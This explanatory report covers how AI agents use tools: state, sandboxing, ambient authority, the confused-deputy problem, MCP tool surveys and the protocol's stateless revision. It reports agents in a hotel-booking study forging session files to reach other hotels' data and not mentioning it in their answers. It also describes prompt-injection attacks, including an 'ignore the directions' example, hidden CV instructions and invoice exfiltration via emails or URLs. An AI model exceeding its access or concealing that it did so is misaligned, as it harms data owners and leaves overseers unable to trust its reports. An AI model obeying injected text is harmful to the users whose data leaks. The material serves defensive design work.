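# Tools for AI Agents by Function, State and Isolation

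## Tools, state, isolation and ambient authority

A language model produces text. On its own it can draft an email, but it can't send one or look up what a company invoiced last month. Developers add such abilities with tools, which are programs the model can call, each with a name, a description and typed arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, offers it the tools, runs its calls and applies any permissions the developer has set. An agent is a language model that a harness runs in a loop, returning the results of its tool calls to it.

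Agents use tools to search the web, write and test programs, operate browsers and issue refunds. The damage a bad call can do varies widely, depending on the tool's function, whether anything persists after the call, and how much of the surrounding system the running program can access. Developers describe these properties with words such as "stateless" and "sandboxed", but some of these words have two meanings. Researchers in operating-system security worked through part of the problem decades ago under other names.

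### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an agent to find last month's invoices, add them up in code and email the total to an accountant. The harness offers the model three tools, such as `search_invoices`, `run_python` and `send_email`. For each one, the developer has written a short description and a schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. Anthropic's guide *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a weather tool named `get_weather`, which has a one-sentence description and takes only a location. The invoice search would look much the same, with a start date and an end date instead of the location.

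The first call goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with the descriptions and schemas of all three tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request instead of an answer: the name `search_invoices`, with 1 November and 30 November 2026 as the arguments.
3. The harness checks that the request fits the schema and runs the database query.
4. The harness adds the result, three invoices for 1,200, 850 and 2,310 euros, to the conversation as text and sends the conversation back to the model.

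The amounts are now in the model's context, the text it works from, and the loop repeats. The model outputs a call to `run_python` with a line of code that adds the three numbers, and the tool returns 4,360. The model then outputs a call to `send_email` with the accountant's address, a subject and a sentence giving the total. The harness passes the message to a mail server and returns a short confirmation. On the next turn, the model writes a reply to the user with no tool call, and the loop stops.

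"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. For a developer's tool, the model receives only the schema and the text that comes back, not the code. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, where they define an agent as a model plus a harness. In their account, a call that the model proposes is not yet an action, because the harness can still reject or repair it. They give the harness six jobs: turning raw signals into something the model can use, choosing what enters the context, running the loop, translating requests into operations, storing what has to persist, and checking and constraining the rest. Permissions and sandboxes belong to the checking job.

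Not every tool has to run on the developer's own machines. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, where a single request can trigger several searches before the developer's application receives a reply. A tool's location determines which files and networks it could reach.

In the invoice task, `search_invoices` is a retrieval tool, meant to bring information into the context. `run_python` is an execution tool, which runs code or commands or operates other software. `send_email` is a communication tool, which delivers content to a person, another agent or an outside service. These labels describe a tool's purpose and are a poor guide to what it can do. Python code can open network connections, so on an ordinary computer `run_python` can send an email too. The boundaries between these categories vary somewhat across published classifications of agent tools.

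### What a tool keeps and what it changes

One line covers the ways a call can relate to the world around it:

(output, new state) = f(arguments, old state)

Here f is the tool, and the state is everything besides the arguments that a call can depend on or alter, such as database rows, files, mailboxes and the variables in a running Python session. In a pure computation, the output depends only on the arguments, and the state doesn't change. Adding 1,200, 850 and 2,310 always gives 4,360. When a tool reads, its output also depends on the state, but the state still doesn't change. The same invoice search may return three rows on Tuesday and four on Friday because a late invoice came in. When a tool writes, it changes the state, for example by marking an invoice as paid. A tool has memory between calls when one call leaves something behind that a later call to the same tool uses. If `run_python`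 keeps its session open, the agent can store the sum in a variable `total` and ask for `total * 1.2` two calls later. In a fresh session, that request would fail.

It is easy to run remembering and writing together. Splitting the state in two keeps them apart. Let m be what the tool itself holds from one call to the next, and w the rest of the world:

(output, new m, new w) = f(arguments, m, w)

A stateless tool has no m, so each call must include everything the tool needs. A tool with no lasting effect leaves w unchanged. A tool can have either property without the other. `send_email` may well be stateless, since it takes an address and a text, passes them on and keeps nothing, but the call leaves a message in the accountant's inbox that nobody can retract. The open Python session has state because it keeps variables between calls, but if it has no access to files or the network, closing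 it removes every trace.

Some authors call a tool stateful when its later results depend on earlier calls, and others when its actions have lasting effects. The first sense is more useful, because "lasting effect" already expresses the second. A read-only tool should change nothing outside the model's context, but it can still be stateful, like a search tool that keeps its place in a long list of results. The distinction between m and w depends on what counts as part of the tool. For example, a program that writes notes to a file keeps nothing in its own process, but the file is still there at the next call.

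These differences show up when something fails. If the connection drops just after the harness requests an invoice search, the harness can repeat the request. If it drops just after a request to send an email, repeating the request may send the accountant two messages, and a tool that keeps no state cannot recognise the repeat. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service detect duplicates. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a permission checker that refuses a call with side effects if the call needs such a key and has none.

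An agent whose tools are all stateless still has a memory, because the harness sends the full conversation with every request to the model. It has to do this because the interface to the model is also stateless, as Deno, the maker of a JavaScript runtime, notes in a sample agent program. The text of an invoice from the first call is therefore still in the context when the model writes the email in the third.

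### Sandboxed and ambient access

If the harness runs `run_python` directly on the user's laptop, the program runs as the user. It needs no files to add three numbers, but it could read the user's tax returns and saved login tokens and contact any address on the internet. This is ambient access, in which the tool has the files, credentials and network of the user or machine around it. The alternative is a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits which files, processes and network destinations a running program can reach. Guo and colleagues also include limits on resource use in their definition, and they distinguish sandboxes from approval rules, which require a person to authorise an action before the harness carries it out. A sandbox with a scratch folder and no network would be enough to calculate the invoice total.

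The word "ambient" comes from the study of access control, the rules that determine who may do what in a system. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises but does not select. Its example is opening a file on Unix. To read the invoices, a program calls `open("invoices.csv")`. The call names the file but includes no proof that the program may open it. The operating system checks the file's permissions for the user running the program to decide whether to open it. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open when the right person approaches.

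Under ambient authority, a program names the resource it wants without presenting a specific permission for it. This is convenient, and Unix and Windows both work this way. It becomes a problem when a program acts for more than one party, because the program can't specify whose permission it is using.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about which language features people used in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging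 output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The faulty line of code is hard to identify, and Hardy considers several possible fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory's name didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its own authority and its caller's, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

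The problem, he says, is that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep the authority it gets from one separate from the authority it gets from the other. This is why it is called a confused deputy, which is a program that a less privileged party leads to misuse its legitimate authority.

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, so the attack couldn't begin, and the compiler wouldn't need to inspect file names. A Unix file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file, is close to a capability. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, uses descriptors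 to fix the compiler. A small launcher with limited rights opens the debug file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which never handles the file name.

Most systems rely on access lists instead. Both approaches can be described with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell lists what that user may do with that file. An access list is one column, stored with the file, and a set of capabilities is one row, stored with whoever holds the rights. Miller and colleagues argue that the two approaches differ in the direction of their references, although many people have concluded that they are equivalent because they seem to contain the same information. An access list points to users, so a program must find the file by some separate means, usually a name, and the name can come from one party while the permission comes from another. A capability points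 to the file, so whoever passes it on passes the name and the permission together. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, 2016).

Access lists let administrators grant access to people they know and revoke it by removing a name, whereas nobody can take a capability back from the program that holds it. Miller and colleagues make revocation possible with a forwarder. The owner hands out a reference to the forwarder, which relays requests to the real resource until the owner switches it off. They also concede that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee safety. A program that holds several capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds has the same problem as the compiler. Capabilities can also be too broad. *Authorization Architectures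 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that one as wide as "email API" gives an agent far more authority than it needs. For the invoice task, the right to send one message to one accountant would be enough.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, to make it follow their instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reported early examples from Riley Goodside. In one, Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and give "Haha pwned!!" as the translation, and the model did so.

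In that example, Goodside typed the attack into the prompt. With an agent, an attack can also arrive through a tool, and the attacker needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the invoice task, a supplier could put white text in a PDF asking for copies of all the other invoices to be sent to an outside address. The retrieval tool would bring that text into the context, and the agent could then use the communication tool to send the copies.

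SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix it by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model has no separate place for data and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to concentrate on limiting what a misled model can do.

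*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model is a harder case than the compiler. An agent holds more authority than the current request needs, and the model selects which part to use. The selection comes from a random process, so testing can't certify it. A long run of passed trials bounds the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Instructions and data also come in through the same channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the user. Hardy could rely on the compiler to use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output every time, but Baig and colleagues see no way to get that reliability from a model.

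*Authorization Architectures* presents capabilities more favorably. It argues that if a component can exercise only the authority that comes with the references it holds, untrusted text can't make it use unrelated authority, so the confused deputy problem cannot arise. The protection depends heavily on how many references the model can choose between. An agent whose only capability is to email the accountant can't send invoices to a stranger, even if the PDF contains instructions to do so. If the agent also has capabilities for emailing forty suppliers, it can still send the wrong invoices to the wrong recipient, since the model picks the recipient.

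How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and on how many times the attacker tries. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies use for high volumes, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Among the strongest results is a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. In 129 browser scenarios, attackers never succeeded when extra software scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions, and the success rate without that software was 3.7%.

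Training helps too, up to a point. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes small models that researchers trained to check each action against the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then worked less than half a percent of the time, but attackers who could rewrite their text over around 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 difficult cases. These rates are low enough for many purposes, but too high if nothing else prevents instructions in a stranger's PDF from moving money out of the company's bank account.

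The harness could check permissions, since it handles every call before anything happens, but by default it often doesn't. Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools are available to the model, but none checks by default whether a particular call with particular arguments is permitted. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate stopped the identical call because the account wasn't on a list that the operator had written in advance and the model could not edit. Under the default settings, giving an agent `send_email` therefore lets it send any email the model writes.

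### A confined program with a powerful credential

A tool can run in a tight sandbox and still have broad ambient access. Suppose `run_python` runs in a sandbox with no personal files and one permitted network destination, the company's accounting service. If the harness also puts a password in the sandbox that opens every customer's books, the code can read all of them without trying to escape. Assessing a tool's access therefore means looking at its reach, which is everything it can read, change or contact, directly or through a service it may use.

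Baig and colleagues measured something close to this with a hotel-booking system. The agent was working for one hotel, but its account had rights to three. Its tool took a hotel's identifier as an argument, and the server checked that the account had rights to that hotel. The researchers then made a normal-sounding request for the same figures from another hotel, for comparison. The agent tried to fetch them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server returned them all 26 times. Two of those trials used small models with no command line or file access, so there was little left to confine, but the server still returned the other hotel's data because the credential covered it. If E is the set of hotels on the account, the reachable data is the union of Rows(t) over every t in E, however narrow the current task.

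When the agent was told not to touch other hotels, it leaked nothing in 33 trials, though the true leak rate could still be as high as 10%. The researchers also removed the hotel argument from the tool, so that the server read the hotel from a session file. In 56 trials, the server accepted no call that named another hotel, but twelve agents still got other hotels' data by using their ambient command-line access to forge or edit the session file. They didn't mention this in their answers.

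Command-line access makes the forgery possible, but whether an agent commits it varies from model to model and can change with an update. To test whether this access caused the leaks, Baig and colleagues ran one Claude model with and without it, and the model forged nothing in 15 trials of either kind. The operator has firmer control over the access and the credential. A session file that the agent cannot write, or a signed token that it cannot forge, closes this route for every model.

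## Two attempts to classify agent tools and a count of 177,000 of them

Retrieval, execution and communication are rough labels, and others divide tools differently. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a workshop with about 140 experts to look for a shared vocabulary. With one, developers could tell their customers what an agent's tools can do, and outside researchers could report incidents by type of tool. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a note from August 2025, gives the results.

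### CAISI's two tables

The participants came up with seven ways to sort tools:

- **Function:** what action does the tool make possible?
- **Access:** can it reach outside resources, and can it write to them?
- **Risk:** how severe is the possible harm, does it linger, and can anyone reverse it?
- **Reliability:** does the tool work consistently, and can a given model use it consistently?
- **Modality:** does the model operate it through text, robot commands or some other form?
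- **Monitoring:** how easily can people observe its effects?
- **Autonomy:** how much can the agent do with it without the user stepping in?

The participants didn't settle on one. Several of these properties depend on the deployment as much as on the tool, since the same email tool is riskier in a bank than in a test account. When describing risk, the participants used "stateful" for actions with lasting effects, not for tools that remember earlier calls.

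NIST developed two of the seven, function and access, into tables. The functional table groups tools by purpose: perception, reasoning or action. The last column below adds the closest of the three labels used so far in this report.

| Purpose | Type | Examples | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, monitoring, diagnostics, screen contents, voice, internet search, the physical world | Retrieval |
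| Reasoning | Planning | Task decomposition, path-finding models | None |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Scratchpads, calculators, simulations | Execution, in part |
| Reasoning | Resource management | Memory, self-management | None |
| Action | Authentication | Logins, CAPTCHAs, wallets | None |
| Action | Computer use | Operating applications, websites or a whole computer | Execution |
| Action | Running code | Sandboxed interpreters, development environments, file operations | Execution |
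| Action | Software extensions | Calendars, social media interfaces | Communication, in part |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arms, laboratory tools, robots | None |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls | Communication |
| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, third-party agents, multi-agent simulation | Communication |

Retrieval matches perception well. Communication is spread over three rows, and email, probably the most common case, isn't among the examples. Execution is split between reasoning, which includes a calculator, and action, which includes a code interpreter, though `run_python` was doing a calculator's work when it added up three invoices. Memory counts as reasoning, but a memory tool may write a file that affects what the agent does weeks later. Authentication matches none of the three labels, because a login mostly gives the agent authority to use through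 its other tools.

The functional table puts sandboxed interpreters and ordinary code execution in the same row, so it doesn't distinguish `run_python` in an empty sandbox from `run_python` on the user's laptop. The access table comes closer to separating them, because it sorts by what a tool may write and by whether the agent works among trusted or untrusted material, but its cells hold whole agent systems instead of single tools.

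| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a document collection | Using one application through its screen or programming interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes a report | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns measure how much an agent can write but not how much it can read. An assistant that searches one folder belongs in the same cell as one that searches every mailbox in the company. The hotel-booking tool that Baig and colleagues tested also belongs there, because it only read figures from a company server, even though it returned figures for hotels outside the task.

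### Sorting 177,000 public tools

*How are AI agents used?*, by Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, applies the functional scheme to tools that anyone can download. These tools come in packages called servers, each of which offers one or more tools to any compatible agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Stein searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for repositories that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, a public registry. This gave 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. The remaining 19,388 servers listed 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

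The same model then sorted the tools. It received each tool's name, description and argument schema, and a summary of the server, and had to answer with a single number from a version of CAISI's functional table. The prompt included four solved examples: a tool that fetches database records is a sensor, one that calculates statistics is analysis, one that executes a trade is a software extension, and one that runs Python is code execution.

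Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of 100 items each. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether an item was for perception, reasoning or action, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. This level of agreement is good enough to estimate the broad share of tools in each category, but many individual tools may be misclassified.

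| Purpose | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of published tools look things up, but most downloads are of action tools, which change things. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein also separated general-purpose tools, such as a browser that can open any site, from narrow ones that work with a single service. General-purpose tools make up 14.3% of tools but 45.4% of downloads. This classification is less reliable, since people agreed with the model on it only 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3.

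Readers can agree closely about a tool's description even when the description is wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. Most of the mismatches concerned the tool's main function, and often the code did less than the description said. About a quarter were side effects missing from the description. In one illustration, a tool described as looking up the weather also saves the city to a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. A judge with only the description would label the tool perception, and a developer would probably assume that it stores nothing.

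MCP lets publishers attach hints that mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world, but nothing enforces these hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints from 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that one publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool, accounted for 45% of those tools. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints at all. A harness that relied on the hints would have none for nearly half of the other publishers' tools and only unverified ones for the rest.

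### What downloads leave out

Each download counts as one installation, whether the agent later calls the tool a thousand times or never. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and those figures omit cached copies, private mirrors, code taken directly from its source and connectors that a chatbot company has already installed for its users. Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

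There is a further problem with counting by installation. People install servers, not tools, so Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If server s has d_s downloads and n_s tools, of which a_s are action tools, then

action share = Σ d_s a_s / Σ d_s n_s

Suppose 1,000 people install a server with a single search tool, and 100 people install a browser server with 20 tools, 15 of them for clicking and typing. Action tools then account for 1,500 of the 3,000 tool installations, or 50%, although only one server installation in eleven gave an agent any way to act. The bias could run the other way if action tools tend to come in small packages. Package sizes vary a lot. Among the 195 working servers examined in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026), the median had 8 tools and the largest had 300.

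Downloads are also very concentrated. On NPM, the main package registry for JavaScript, 13 servers account for 79.3% of downloads, so mislabeling a few popular servers could shift the totals. Download figures also exclude a growing share of servers, which run remotely and don't need to be installed. Afsar took two snapshots of the official MCP registry 39 days apart in the summer of 2026. Between them, the share of servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, passing the share available only as local installations.

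A count of published tools may include many that don't work. Afsar drew 400 installable servers at random and tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or making repairs. Of these, 37.5% failed to start for reasons other than a missing password. Stein's collection may contain fewer such servers because each entry needed at least one star and was checked, but nobody ran the servers in it to test this.

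The rise in action tools is probably real despite all this, because it is large and even steeper among servers from registered companies, where action tools went from 21% to 71% of downloads. The exact percentages are much less reliable than the direction of the change.

Logs of actual calls would be better evidence, where they exist. *AgentLogs* (2026) gathers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot agent. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls and shell commands 37.4%. Even these categories mix reading and writing, since "file operations" covers both viewing and editing a file.

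### Tool sets in thirteen coding agents

A registry shows which tools are available, but not which ones designers combine in an agent. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to compare them along 12 dimensions, including their tools, their memory and where they run commands. The number of tools available to the model ranges from 0 to 37. Aider gives the model none; the user picks the files, and the model writes its edits as text for the harness to apply. Moatless Tools has 37, including separate tools for finding a class, a function or a snippet of code, though a typical session uses only about 15.

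AutoCodeRover fixes a bug in two phases. In the first, the model looks for the faulty code with eight tools that can only search or read. In the second, it writes a patch as text, without tools. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has more than twenty tools. One of them, `request_permissions`, lets the model ask during a session for more access than its sandbox allows, so a description of the agent's permissions at the start of a session may be out of date by the end.

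The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. mini-swe-agent has one tool, a shell called `bash`, and can read, search, edit and run code with it. AutoCodeRover's eight search tools can do far less. Rombaut therefore counts capabilities as well as tools, and finds that the agents differ much less in their capabilities. Almost every agent that lets the model choose its own steps can read, search, edit and run code.

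### Eight tools on three axes

Suppose the company with the invoices gives its agent eight common tools, set up as in the table below. The function column has the label used here, followed by CAISI's purpose in brackets. Separate columns list what each tool keeps between calls and what it can change elsewhere.

| Tool and set-up | Function | Keeps between calls | Can change elsewhere | Isolation and access |
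|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search on the provider's servers | Retrieval (perception) | Nothing | Nothing, but the query leaves the company | Separate from the user's files; reads the open web |
| Document search through a company account | Retrieval (perception) | Nothing | Nothing | Ambient: every document the account can open |
| Calculator inside the harness | Execution (reasoning) | Nothing | Nothing | No sandbox, but accepts only arithmetic |
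| Hosted Python with an open session | Execution (action) | Variables and scratch files | Nothing | Sandbox with no network |
| Shell on the user's laptop, new process for each call | Execution (action) | Nothing in the process | Any file or service the user can change | Ambient: the user's files, credentials and network |
| Browser with the user's logins | Execution (action) | Open pages, cookies, logins | Anything the user can do on a website | Ambient: the user's accounts |
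| Email from the user's mailbox | Communication (action) | Nothing | Messages in other people's inboxes | Ambient: any recipient |
| Memory file in one folder | No good fit (reasoning) | Notes, across sessions | Nothing | Confined to that folder |

Hosted Python and the local shell have the same function, but the shell can do far more damage, even though it keeps less state between calls.

Most of these entries depend on the set-up. If the browser starts with a fresh profile instead of the user's logins, its name, description and schema stay the same, but the agent can no longer use the company's bank account through it. The calculator's row is correct only if the program is limited to arithmetic. Some programmers build a calculator by passing the input to Python's `eval` function, which runs any Python expression it gets with all the access of the harness.

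The memory file is the hardest to place. It brings text into the context, like a retrieval tool, but the agent wrote that text itself. According to Rombaut, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a tool that appends notes to a file, which the harness loads into the model's instructions in later sessions. CAISI's functional table lists this as resource management, which sounds harmless, but the tool can change the agent's future instructions.

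### If a shell can do everything

A shell can search documents, do arithmetic, run Python, fetch web pages, send email and write notes. A browser with the right logins can do most of that too. Readers may therefore learn little from the label "execution tool", or from a table that gives the shell one row out of eight.

Researchers label shell calls in incompatible ways. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) counts every call to Bash, a common shell, as executing or writing. In *EPISTEME* (2026), agents had to declare the purpose of each call as they made it, and they declared 96.3% of 3,714 shell calls read-only. These declarations may be inaccurate, partly because many of the calls ran tests, which execute whatever code the tests contain. But if they are even roughly right, the blanket label is wrong for most individual calls. The declarations, however, understate what a shell can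 do, since an agent that has used its shell only for reading can delete a folder with the next command.

Removing tools by function doesn't solve this if the agent can still use the shell. OpenCode, another agent in Rombaut's study, has a planning mode that blocks the file-editing tools for most paths but leaves the shell available. A shell command can also edit files, and OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox to stop it, though the user may get a chance to refuse the command.

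The objection is right about general-purpose tools but much weaker for narrow ones. Stein's example of a narrow tool is one that transfers cryptocurrency, which has an obvious use and an obvious risk. A browser, by contrast, may download either a file the user needs or malware. A functional label is therefore informative for the transfer tool but nearly useless for the browser. This is a serious limitation because general-purpose tools make up nearly half of downloads. Stein accepts that if the trend continues, counting tools will reveal less and less about what agents do.

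The remedy is to state a tool's permissions and environment along with its function, which means using both of CAISI's tables. "Shell" alone describes very little. "Shell that can write only in the project folder, has no network, and works on code the company wrote" rules out emailing the invoices and reading the user's tax returns, provided something outside the model enforces those limits. *Agentao* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the harness stores a read-only flag with each tool and sets a mode for each session. In read-only mode, the harness refuses any tool without the flag. In workspace-write mode, it allows controlled file edits, asks the user about broad shell or network commands, and refuses destructive commands.

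Even a read-only tool can send data out. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses tool descriptions to sort the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It finds 24 that write or send something and 44 that only read the user's own data. It puts the last one, `get_webpage`, in a separate category. This tool retrieves pages and changes nothing on the user's side, but the model chooses the address it requests, and an address can contain data. For example, an injected instruction could get the agent to request a page whose address ends in an invoice total, which would reveal the total to the website's owner.

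CAISI's access table puts an agent that only searches and reads the web in the read-only column, although every page request can carry information out. The table omits which sites the agent can contact. If an allowlist (a list of permitted network destinations) contained only three suppliers' websites, `get_webpage` could still send the total out, but only to those suppliers.

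## The Model Context Protocol's move from sessions to stateless requests

All the tools Stein counted use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On 28 July 2026 its maintainers released a version they call stateless because each request now includes the information a server needs to interpret it. Tools can still keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser page, but their developers now have to arrange this without help from the protocol.

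### Clients, servers and tools

An MCP client is the part of the harness that exchanges messages with MCP servers, the packages that contain the tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two main messages. The client sends `tools/list` to get a list of a server's tools, and `tools/call` to have the server run the one the model has picked. Any agent with an MCP client can therefore use the same server.

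Some servers run locally, as processes that the client starts on the user's computer, inside or outside the agent's sandbox depending on the product. Remote servers run on a company's machines and receive requests over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Sessions caused most of their problems with remote servers.

### One search under two versions

Suppose the model calls a remote tool named `search` with the query "otters". Under the version of November 2025, the search went like this:

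1. The client sent an `initialize` request with its name, its protocol version and the optional features it supported.
2. The server replied with its own version and features. It could add a session identifier in a header, a labelled line at the top of an HTTP message.
3. The client confirmed that it was ready.
4. The client sent the `tools/call` request for `search`, with the session identifier in a header.
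5. The server used the identifier to find the session, ran the search and returned the results.

The handshake in the first three steps was compulsory, but the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) made it optional for servers to issue an identifier. If a server issued one, the client had to include it in every later request.

This works well with one copy of the server. A busy service runs several copies behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests among them. If copy A holds the session in memory and the next request goes to copy B, B has no record of the session. With three copies and random distribution, two out of three requests on average reach a copy without the session. Operators could always send each client back to the same copy (sticky routing) or give all the copies a shared session store. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) argues against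 sticky routing because it can spread the load unevenly, and because a session held by one copy disappears if that copy fails. Google ran into these limits when it deployed MCP servers across its cloud, and it helped found the working group that redesigned the protocol.

Under the July 2026 version, the client can send the search as its first and only request. The headers give the protocol version, the method (`tools/call`) and the tool's name (`search`). The body contains the query and a block called `_meta`, which repeats the protocol version and lists the client's optional features. MCP calls these features "capabilities", a term unrelated to Hardy's use of the word. Any copy of the server can answer. If the server doesn't support the client's version, it returns a list of the versions it does support, and the client tries again.

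Developers should copy the `_meta` block from the final specification, not the earlier examples. In the Model Context Protocol release candidate from May, the block in the sample search has only the client's name and version. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) shows the complete form, with the protocol version and feature list that every request must include.

The headers let a gateway sort or limit requests without reading their bodies. An attacker could exploit this by putting `search` in the header to get past the gateway and `delete_files` in the body for the server to run. The specification therefore requires servers to reject any request whose headers and body don't match.

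### Sessions without a fixed length

Even with a single copy of the server, a developer couldn't tell how long a session would last, because clients handled sessions differently, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026). ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no clients resumed a session after a disconnection.

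A shop that tied its basket to the session would therefore lose the basket in ChatGPT before the user added a second item. In a desktop program, every conversation would share the same basket. In September 2025, a developer of a browser server reported that ChatGPT and Claude.ai were both closing the session after each call and losing the browser's state. Sharing state between conversations can also be a security problem. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, warns that when two conversations share state through one server, instructions from one can influence the other.

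Sessions also led to many unnecessary requests. A server could change its list of tools during a session, for example by showing a `query` tool only after the model had called `connect_database`. A client therefore couldn't assume that a list from one session was valid in another. If an agent started 20 subagents, each with access to five servers, the clients had to request 100 lists, even if no list changed. The new version forbids lists that vary by connection, so five requests are enough. A server can still show different tools to users with different permissions.

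### Four places where state can live

Someone who buys shoes through an agent creates state in four places, and the revision removes it from only one.

| Place | What it holds during the purchase | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The connection | Agreed protocol version, optional features, session identifier | Removed; each request states its own version and features |
| The tool's server | The contents of the basket | Still there |
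| The model's context | The conversation and earlier tool results | Still there, and now includes the basket's identifier |
| The outside world | The order, the card payment, the parcel | Still there |

The first row has a small exception. A client can still open a long-lived stream to receive notifications of changes, such as a new tool, and the server has to keep track of that stream while it is open. Hefner and Roth answer "Not entirely" to the question of whether their proposal makes MCP fully stateless.

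In the notation used earlier, a shop's m, the state it holds between calls, is a table of baskets, and the server needs a key to find the right one. With sessions, the client's software supplied the key in a header that the model never saw. Now the model supplies it as an argument:

before: basket = m[session identifier]

after: basket = m[basket_id]

The shop's tools are still stateful in the same sense, because the table remains. An MCP server is called "stateless" because of how it reads requests, and it may still keep baskets, browsers or notes from earlier conversations.

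Under the new version, a shop that runs several copies of its server still needs a database that all of them can use. If copy A keeps the table in its own memory, copy B can't find the basket, however complete the request is. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, requests can go to any copy without shared storage. That is true of `search`, which needs no basket, but not of requests that need a basket stored on the server.

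### A basket and its handle

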